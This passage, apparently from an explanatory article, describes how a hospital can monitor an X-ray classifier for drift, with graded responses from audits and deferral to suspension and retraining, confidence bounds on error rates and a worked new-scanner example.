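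Brady and colleagues also advise re-evaluating the model when the manufacturer releases a new version, because an improvement seen elsewhere may not carry over to local patients. Changes in equipment, imaging protocols or the patient population can also trigger a re-evaluation. A hospital should check more often when the possible harm to patients is greater. It should also count the X-rays that the classifier fails to process, because an error rate would leave them out.

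The advice is to write an escalation plan that covers whom to notify, what to do and how the department will work while staff investigate. The advice does not specify how many errors should trigger each step.

### Graded responses

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes Drift2Act, a system that connects alerts to specific actions. Drift2Act uses changes in inputs, uncertainty and calibration to estimate which kind of drift is occurring. It then requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper confidence bound on the current error rate. If the bound is below a set limit, the model keeps running and the system makes only corrections that need few resources. If the bound is above the limit, people take over the cases, and the system can return to an earlier model or retrain. Minimum waiting times prevent it from switching models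 or retraining too often.

Lamaakal and colleagues report that their system almost never operated unsafely on tissue slides, pictures in different styles and an artificial data stream. However, it learns to recognise types of drift from artificial examples, and real drift may look different.

A hospital could use similar steps, though nobody has tested the ones below. The limit is the highest error rate the hospital will accept among cases the model decides without human review.

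| Response | When to start | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum random audit | When the classifier goes into use | When the classifier is retired |
| Larger audit sample | Any alert, a new scanner or a new model version | The larger sample shows an error rate below the limit |
| Deferral of one group | Errors in the group are above the limit, or the group is new and has too few labels | New labels from the group show errors below the limit |
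| Suspension | Errors are above the limit in most groups, or staff cannot identify the affected cases | A check of the whole model on recent cases shows errors below the limit |
| Repair or retraining | Staff have found a lasting cause | The corrected model passes a test on recent cases that it did not train on |

Staff don't have to follow the steps in order. If a faulty update reverses black and white in every image, they should suspend the classifier at once, without waiting for labels. Deferring cases to radiologists doesn't solve the problem if they can't handle the extra work, or if they make more mistakes on those cases than the classifier does.

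### Evidence for moving up or down

A measured error rate may be above or below the limit by chance. Suppose the limit is 8% and radiologists audit 400 randomly chosen automatic cases. The table gives separate lower and upper bounds on the true error rate, each at 95% confidence.

| Errors in 400 | Measured rate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.0% | | 7.2% | Below the limit |
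| 30 | 7.5% | 5.4% | 10.0% | Unclear |
| 48 | 12.0% | 9.4% | | Above the limit |

In the unclear case, the hospital has to decide which mistake is worse. Drift2Act treats a model as unsafe until labels show otherwise, so people would take over the cases. This protects patients but can cause a lot of unnecessary work. With 5 errors in 100, the measured rate is also 5%, but the upper bound is about 10%, so a good classifier would fail only because the audit was small. A hospital could apply this strict rule to new or repaired models, and let an established one run during a larger audit. If staff recalculate the bounds after every label, the bounds need to be time-uniform.

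Suppose a new scanner triggers an input-shift alert. Radiologists label 100 of its X-rays and find that the classifier got 15 wrong, which puts the lower bound on its error rate for that scanner at about 9%. The hospital defers all X-rays from that scanner but keeps using the classifier on the others. Staff find that the scores have shifted and set a new threshold for the scanner. Radiologists then label 400 new X-rays from it and find 20 errors, which is few enough to end the deferral. The original 100 cannot count towards this decision because staff used them to choose the threshold.

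The input-shift alert would still sound every week because the new scanner's images still differ from the old reference batch. Merkow and colleagues recommend choosing a new reference batch from a period that staff have audited. When they did so with X-rays from late 2020, their score returned to its normal range. The audit has to come first because a new reference batch silences the alert whether or not anyone has fixed the classifier.
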